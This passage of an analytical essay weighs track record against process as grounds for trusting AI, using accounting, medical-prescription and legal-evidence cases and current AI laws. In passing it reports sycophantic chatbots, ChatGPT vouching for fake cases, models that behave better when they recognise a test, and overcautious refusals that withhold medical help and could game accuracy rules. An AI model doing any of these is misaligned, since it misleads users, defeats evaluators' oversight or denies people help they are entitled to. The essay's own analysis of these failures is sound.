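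A certificate is a more direct sign of a good process, but it doesn't reliably raise trust either. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites two studies in which labels or certificates had no effect, and a third that found labels help only systems people don't already consider trustworthy. One of the first two studies suggested that participants hadn't understood the label, and people who don't know what a certificate requires have little reason to respond to it.

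Warnings are meant to make people more cautious about accepting AI answers. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered trust in the chatbot. But the warning did not significantly reduce people's conviction that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship.

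The paper's results only weakly support the contrast in its title. The warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the first change was statistically significant, but the two were almost the same size, so it is safer to conclude that the warnings had very little effect.

### Whether people's trust protects them

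People's trust in AI responds to its track record when they are shown it. Trust also responds to process, but a nominal overseer can raise approval as much as a large cut in errors, and an independent audit may not raise it at all. Some trust in AI has little to do with track record or process. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations. They mostly chose AI for factual questions, and those who distrusted priests, friends and other adults chose it more often. The sample is tiny, but it is plausible that some people turn to AI because they distrust other people, which is not evidence that the AI is right.

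None of these experiments followed patients making medical decisions over months. People may become more careful after a chatbot misleads them, but only if they discover the mistakes. Otherwise, their safety depends on whoever measured the chatbot's accuracy and decided to offer it to them.

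## Deciding when to rely on an AI system in practice

A hospital, bank or accounting firm usually has time to gather evidence before it relies on an AI system. How much evidence it needs depends mainly on how much damage an error would do, how much effort checking takes, how soon errors are found, how much the task changes, and whether errors harm others.

### When to stop checking

Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI system to prepare its customers' tax returns. An uncaught mistake costs $5,000 on average. An accountant can check a return for $40 and will find any mistake in it. If the system gets a share *p* of returns wrong, skipping the check costs an average of 5,000*p* dollars per return. Skipping the check saves money only if *p* is below 40 ÷ 5,000, or 0.8%. By the 3/*n* rule, the firm needs about 375 checked returns without a mistake to support the claim that *p* is below 0.8%,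 and those returns must be representative of the ones it will stop checking.

A system that was wrong 0.5% of the time would be good enough, but it would have only a 15% chance of getting through 375 returns without a mistake. Even a system that was wrong 0.2% of the time would fail the test more often than not. The firm could plan from the start to allow one mistake, but it would then have to check about 590 returns.

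*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a version of the rule that allows for errors accountants miss. If 0.5% of returns are still wrong after an accountant has checked them, checking is worthwhile only when the system's error rate is above 1.3%. The paper also warns against treating similar documents as independent cases, so 375 returns from employees of one company might provide little more evidence than a few independent ones.

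Checking a draft takes the accountant's time and can also delay work on other drafts. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this delay for a reviewer with a backlog. The longer the queue, the riskier a draft has to be before it is worth checking. On this model, the firm would check less in its busiest month even if the system were no more accurate.

A system that shows where it might be wrong takes less work to check. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested 72 combinations of task, model and setup on financial documents. The system could pass a demonstration, meaning one correct run on one case, in 57 of them. Only 32 met a stricter standard, which included 99% accuracy and, where they applied, consistent answers, genuine citations and informative statements of confidence. When a system stated no confidence, reviewers had to check everything, because they couldn't tell where mistakes were more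 likely. Asking for citations and stated confidence cut the share they had to check to 49%, and kept the remaining errors within 1% in 17 of 20 cases. The accounting firm would need a limit below 1%.

Another AI system can do some of the checking. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer learned the drafts' error rate, along with costs that made a full check worthwhile when that rate was above 4.5%. Almost every review checked either everything or nothing, and the switch came near that threshold, so a reviewer with too low a figure for the error rate might check nothing. Buying a better system may be cheaper than adding a check. In a small comparison, a weaker model with a reviewer cost 2.2 times as much as a stronger model alone, and neither let a mistake through.

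### Updates, new customers and other people's losses

If the firm prepares 500 returns a month, it can finish its 375 checks in about three weeks. The count goes back to zero when the developer replaces the model, so if that happened every month, the firm would always be checking three-quarters of its returns. It could avoid much of that work by running the new model on old returns, whose right answers it already knows. This works only if those returns still resemble current ones and the developer didn't use them to train the new model.

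When the firm takes on a new kind of customer, it restarts the count only for those customers. Suppose they have foreign income and account for one return in 20. The firm will have to prepare about 7,500 returns, which takes 15 months, before it has checked 375 of theirs. Until then, it can check every return with foreign income and skip the others. If tax law changes, the firm restarts the count for everyone the change affects.

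The tax office may take two years to notice a mistake. A firm that has stopped checking the AI's work gets no warning in the meantime, so it should keep checking a random sample. It could manage with a smaller sample if customers spotted mistakes within days.

The $5,000 should include everybody's losses. If customers bear $4,000 of it, a firm that counts only its own $1,000 will stop checking once the error rate appears to be below 4%, which takes 75 clean returns. At an error rate of 3%, skipping the check would save the firm $10 per return and cost its customers $120. More testing won't correct this, because the firm already knows the error rate and has no financial reason to count its customers' losses. Customers need a process that lets them complain and makes the firm pay for those losses.

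### Four combinations of record and process

An organisation can combine the two grounds roughly as follows:

| | Strong process | Weak process |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong record** | Full reliance | Restricted use |
| **Weak record** | Supervised trial | Refusal |

AI-supported breast screening in Sweden has a strong track record from a large trial, and its process is strong because radiologists still read every mammogram. A hospital with similar patients could rely on the same combination of AI and radiologists.

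AVA-AI, which answers policy questions from a library of World Bank reports, has a fairly strong process but a less certain record. It declines to answer when its reports don't support a claim. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) reports that the system declined 40–70% of questions when it had about 50 reports, and under 10% once it had more than 4,000. More than 2,200 professionals have used it. None of these figures measures how often its answers are right, and they come from a study of AVA-AI that Karnatak also worked on. A careful ministry would run a supervised trial in which staff read the cited reports and someone scores the answers.

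A trial makes more sense when a system's record is too short to judge than when it is long enough to show that the system is bad. Karnatak and colleagues cite tests in which three legal research tools that link their answers to real sources gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some answers cited a real case that didn't support the claim, which a lawyer can discover only by reading the case. The tested versions are now old, but a law firm with such a tool should use it only to find cases that a lawyer will then read.

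By April 2025, ChatGPT had given mostly good answers for months, but OpenAI then changed the model without announcing it. A company using a system that can change this way should restrict it to work where mistakes do little harm or staff can easily spot them. The company could use it more widely if the developer promised a fixed version and notice of changes.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a document citing fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got the answer that they were. The court sanctioned both lawyers and their firm. ChatGPT had no good record at finding cases and offered no way to verify them, so the firm should not have used it for that task, though it could still have used it to edit a letter.

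Refusing to use an AI system is also right in some cases where the people it judges can't object. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan changed only the names on 554 résumés and had three AI models match them to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with White men over names associated with Black men in all 27 comparisons. A rejected applicant would never learn of this bias, so an employer shouldn't use such a model until someone has fixed and retested it.

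### Two proposals for combining the grounds

Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to show competence, falsifiability and virtuous conduct. To check competence, experts would test a system in each field before its release and keep the tests current. For example, a system that learns there is a new pope should also update what it says about the Church's views. Falsifiability means that a system gives its evidence and states what would prove it wrong. Virtuous conduct includes honesty, admitting limits and revising beliefs. Marchal and colleagues also want the public to help decide how much error is acceptable in medicine or law, and they suggest a public log of significant model updates. The accounting firm could use this log to see when to restart its count.

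They concede that a model's displayed reasoning may be a rationalisation, and that people given complex explanations may ignore them or trust the system too much. Evaluators can observe a model's virtue only through its behaviour, so judging virtue also requires a track record. A model that recognises a test may seem more virtuous than it is. The proposal also sets no thresholds, so the firm can't use it to decide whether 375 returns are enough.

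Karnatak and colleagues ask whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular answer. They assume accuracy and add three conditions. First, the system must communicate its limits and keep doing so when the user asks again, which ChatGPT failed to do in *Mata*. Second, the user must be able to inspect and challenge the answer in practice. Third, the system must not discount people's knowledge because of who they are.

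A high score on one condition should not make up for failing another, because averages hide failures. A system that scores 100, 100 and 0 averages 67, more than one that scores 60 on everything. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves the general point and recommends a separate maximum error rate for each critical item, such as the amount or the currency.

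The main practical suggestion is "calibrated friction", or slowing users down in proportion to the risk. A drug-information chatbot might make a pharmacist open the cited trials before accepting an answer that rests on conflicting evidence. These prompts would depend on the evidence the system found, not on its stated confidence, which is often high whether or not the answer is right.

Requiring all three conditions is too strict a test of when someone may believe an answer. Nobody can inspect or question the silent oracle, yet a patient with one urgent question has excellent grounds for believing it. The requirement is more reasonable for professionals, whose clients bear the consequences. But Karnatak and colleagues offer no scoring method, so organisations would have to decide what counts as adequate.

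### Widening authority in stages

Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI service called Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of physician review. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach the pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. According to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, the first 250 reviews apply to each class of drug, so the count would restart whenever the service began renewing a new class.

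The stages are a good idea, but the samples are small. For Legion Health, a second company that renews psychiatric medicines, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. A service with four disagreements in the first 250 would pass, though its true disagreement rate could be as high as about 3.6%. Monthly samples can also miss a sudden decline. If physicians reviewed 5% of a service's 500 monthly renewals, they would see 25. If a bad update raised the error rate to 4%, they would have a 36% chance of finding no errors that month.

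Doctronic's own results are hard to judge. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests by the end of September. Doctronic says the AI agreed with doctors 97% of the time and that no patient was harmed. That agreement rate would fall short of Legion's first threshold. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds.

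The process has gaps too. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that nobody had consulted it and asked the state to suspend the program. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. Michelle Mello of Stanford University criticised the lack of an independent evaluation, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state announced new medical pilots and outside evaluators in October. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but its terms of service cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration.

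Before an organisation widens an AI system's authority, it should decide what would make it stop, since it will be tempted to relax the limit once errors appear. Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, says that approval for one use of AI in healthcare tends to lead quickly to much wider use. Reviewers also need to be able to intervene. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a human reviewer may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work or lack the authority to stop it. An organisation can withdraw a task from an AI system only if it still has people who can do that task.

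### The case against heavy process demands

Critics of such demands argue that they delay accurate tools and keep worse human practice in place. Doctronic says in its proposal, attached to the agreement, that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Requiring the AI to read a patient's full medical record might therefore hold it to a higher standard than many doctors meet. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares that requirement with the information doctors routinely have.

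Delaying the use of an AI system can do harm. If doctors make mistakes in 5% of 10,000 renewals a year and a system would make them in 2%, each year of delay causes 300 extra mistakes. Overly cautious answers can also do harm. Karnatak and colleagues describe a test called IatroBench, in which a psychiatrist who asked how to reduce a medication dose safely got detailed guidance, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral. Of the responses that a physician rated as harmful, an AI judge scored 73% as causing no harm by withholding help. A safety review that relied on such a judge would reward systems for refusing.

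But somebody has to measure the 2% and the 5% before anyone can know that the delay is harmful. Requirements that produce those figures therefore don't delay a tool already known to be accurate. They also needn't keep it from patients, since people in Utah could use Doctronic while physicians were still reviewing every renewal. Organisations should drop paperwork that neither finds mistakes nor helps the people harmed by them. They should also score their doctors on the same cases as the AI system, because otherwise they are comparing the system with an ideal.

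A system that makes fewer mistakes on average can still leave some patients worse off. Some medicines on Doctronic's list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests to be used safely, and an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no public evidence that the system has access to the results. If most of a system's 200 mistakes a year involved such medicines, the state could send those patients to a doctor and let the system renew the other prescriptions.

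## What laws and standards ask for

Utah required Legion Health's AI to agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests, but let the company decide how to reach that target. Few AI laws set a target like this. Most require companies to follow a procedure, such as writing and publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents.

### Performance rules and management rules

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a company's work they target. A technology rule prescribes equipment or steps. A performance rule sets a result that the company must achieve or avoid. A management rule requires the company to plan, which usually means looking for hazards, deciding how to control them, checking that the controls work and keeping records.

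A performance rule suits a fuel pump because an inspector can test the pump without knowing how it works. In the United States, the inspector typically runs five gallons into a measuring can, and the pump fails if the amount is off by more than about half a percent.

Meat is harder to check, because looking at a carcass and smelling it doesn't reveal bacteria. American inspectors used to rely on this method, known as "poke and sniff". In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry companies to study every stage of their production and find the points where they could control a hazard. At each point a company sets its own limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, then monitors it and corrects any failure. The government can read the records and take its own samples.

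Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management rules can be effective when companies differ a lot from each other and regulators have trouble monitoring results. The companies know most about their own risks, so it makes sense for them to choose the controls. But nobody can say exactly what good management is, and a regulator may struggle to tell whether a well-written plan is also a good one.

Much of AI fits this description. A program that reads mammograms and one that drafts contracts fail in different ways, and a false answer, like contaminated meat, can look normal. But some results are easy enough to monitor. Pharmacists can score answers about drug interactions, so a performance rule for those answers is at least possible.

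### What current AI rules require

| Rule | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Appropriate" accuracy, risk management, human oversight | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation | Since August 2, 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
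| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Internal controls, outside auditor, oversight by the board | Auditor by December 31, 2026 |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring accuracy. Under Article 15, high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing, must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The article gives no figure, but it requires providers to state "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use, so a bank that buys a system will at least see the developer's account of its track record. A general chatbot that happens to answer questions about drugs probably isn't a high-risk system, so its users would get no such figure.

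These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to meet them were late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation came into force on July 27, six days before the deadline. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into products. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* points out that the delay doesn't apply to companies whose systems deal directly with people. These companies have to make clear that users are dealing with AI.

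Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to "draw up and keep up-to-date the technical documentation of the model". It must cover how they trained and tested the model and include the test results. Regulators can ask to see it, and companies that build on the model get a version that explains what the model can and can't do. The public gets only a summary of the training data.

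California's SB 53 places its strictest duties on companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. Like the food rules, the law holds companies to limits they choose themselves, so a vague framework will be easy to obey.

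Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules could entrench bad policies, while waiting could leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design the safeguards, requires them to disclose evidence and gives officials some power to check it, which should help lawmakers write better rules later. They admit that California needs more people able to do the checking. One of the report's writers now works for Anthropic and one of its advisers for OpenAI, though its argument doesn't depend on who they are.

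SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), New York's law, like SB 53, covers developers with over $500 million in revenue, and it sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers.

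None of this would help someone who got a wrong answer about two drugs. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapons attack. If a chatbot harmed 1,000 patients one at a time by misinforming them, that would not meet the definition.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

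Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies set up internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks these controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved.

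The Accord has one provision that resembles a performance rule: companies should ensure that their models don't hack into other systems. But it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarizes the Accord's terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The September text had no deadlines. The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

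There are also no rules on who may be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's controls, test a narrow selection of them and then issue a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but she is right that these rules are missing.

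Even an honest auditor may lack good methods. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the ways of testing them. Oversight also depends on how much access auditors get. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's way of letting outsiders evaluate its models will produce meaningful oversight.

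### How much companies disclose

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI companies on how much they reveal about their models. In the 2025 edition the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

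The researchers had made the index more demanding, which accounts for some of the fall. They published it in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the state laws have made companies more open. The index also measures disclosure rather than quality, so a company could score 95 with a well-documented model that was often wrong.

### Why no rule sets a minimum accuracy

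None of the AI rules in the table sets a minimum accuracy for answers. A July 2025 order from President Trump, described in Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that "prioritize accuracy", but it doesn't specify how accurate they have to be.

Lawmakers have set such minimums elsewhere. US medical laboratories take part in checks, usually three times a year, in which they test five samples whose correct results the organisers already know. For most kinds of test, a laboratory has to get four of the five right. For blood types it has to get all five, since a mistake could kill a transfusion patient. The check is crude, because a laboratory that was right only 70% of the time would pass a four-out-of-five round 53% of the time. But a laboratory that fails repeatedly can lose the right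 to perform the test.

A similar rule for chatbots would have several problems. Unlike a laboratory that measures blood sugar, a chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, so its average accuracy depends on what people ask. Many of those questions have no agreed answer. Developers also replace their models every few months, so an accuracy requirement that was hard to meet when a legislature set it might soon be trivial. And the state laws mainly address catastrophes, which officials can't let happen just to measure how often a model fails.

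These are good reasons not to write one number into law for all AI systems, but they are much weaker for a product sold for one purpose. If a company marketed a drug-interaction checker, regulators could have independent pharmacists test it on new questions and publish the results, whether or not they set a minimum score. The EU's accuracy declarations are a step in this direction, although developers measure the accuracy themselves.

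### Paperwork and gaming

*Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) found little empirical evidence on whether management rules improve safety or, as critics usually say, just produce documents. One of the better studies is encouraging. Lori Bennear (2007) compared American factories in states that required plans for reducing toxic pollution with factories in other states. Factories had to write the plans but generally didn't have to carry them out. Even so, factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others. The effect lasted about six years, perhaps because companies had by then made all the easy improvements. Factories reported their own releases, so some of the reduction may have existed only in their reports.

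Performance rules have a different weakness because companies may design products just to pass the test. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as US law allowed. AI models that recognise a test raise a similar concern, though Volkswagen's engineers built in this behaviour deliberately. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Hospitals can similarly check answers that a chatbot has already given to real patients.

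A company can also meet a target honestly and still defeat its purpose. Suppose a law required 99% accuracy from the chatbot that does badly on rare drug questions. Its developer could raise average accuracy from 97% to 99% by making it refuse those questions, without improving any answers. Patients would be worse off if the developer, to be safe, also made it refuse questions it usually got right.

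It can also be hard to tell who caused a bad result. The 1996 food rules required plans and set limits on salmonella. When a Texas meat processor repeatedly failed the salmonella tests, the Department of Agriculture tried to shut it down. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department couldn't do so on that basis, because the bacteria might have arrived in meat the plant had bought. A chatbot's developer could similarly object that a patient never mentioned her kidney disease.

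For now, the paperwork criticism seems the more serious one for AI. Companies can already satisfy several of these rules by publishing documents that nobody compares with results, while there is no required minimum for them to game. Laboratory regulators have found a workable compromise. They set a target score, and to make that score meaningful, they also require laboratories to treat test samples exactly like patients' samples and forbid them to send the samples elsewhere for a second opinion.

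### How courts judge expert evidence

US courts have had to combine the two grounds for decades, because judges and jurors seldom know enough to check an expert's answer. The leading case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), was about a drug. Two families claimed that Bendectin, a medicine for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. Their experts disagreed with the published studies, none of which had found such an effect. The Supreme Court held that a federal judge must decide whether an expert's methods are reliable before a jury hears the testimony, and it suggested asking:

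- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- what its "known or potential rate of error" is;
- whether there are standards for how to apply it;
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

The error rate and the results of testing are forms of track record, while peer review, standards and general acceptance are closer to process. No factor is decisive, and the Court told judges to focus "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate". It softened that instruction in 1997, allowing judges to reject an opinion that goes too far beyond the data.

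In practice, courts have often accepted a respected procedure without a measured error rate. They had been admitting fingerprint evidence for about a century when President Obama's council of science advisers reviewed it in 2016. The council found only two properly designed studies of how often examiners wrongly declare a match. Allowing for chance, the rate could be as high as one in 306 according to one study and one in 18 according to the other.

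### The proposed rule for AI evidence

These safeguards apply to experts, but a party can try to submit a program's output without one, and nobody can cross-examine the program. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the rules of the federal courts, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program but has no idea how it works. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* mentions another example, an AI report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

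The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. An early draft, which UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces, required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet the same requirements as expert testimony, with an exception for basic scientific instruments. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a version for comment, with the Justice Department voting against.

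Many of the comments attacked the wording. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, complained that even an ordinary computer printout counts as machine-generated. It also argued, in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence by showing parties how to do without an expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). Her reply is convincing because a rule that sets conditions for a practice is stricter than no rule. Other critics thought the committee was acting too early, but the American Civil Liberties Union said that parties were already using AI evidence this way, especially in criminal cases.

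In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead. A party offering AI output without an expert witness would have to show that the output will help the judge or jury, "is based on sufficient facts or data", comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The party would also have to notify the other side in advance. It would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the output, but the judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

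Under the committee's explanatory note, judges assessing that proof should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether the other side has had access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, judges should usually exclude the evidence, but a party can overcome this if an expert shows how the system was trained and validation studies show a low error rate. Durán could accept most of this. The silent oracle would meet the error-rate requirement, but no expert could show how it was trained, since nobody knows how it came to work. A judge would therefore probably exclude its answer despite its 99% record. That seems too strict in a civil dispute about a drug, where the alternative may be a human expert who is wrong more often. Exclusion is easier to defend in a criminal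 trial, where the defendant has a strong claim to reasons he can challenge.

The committee has not put the new draft out for comment because it decided to consult technology experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. By early November, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, partly because they could not decide how to define AI. Until they do, defendants may have to find out for themselves how often a facial recognition program is wrong.
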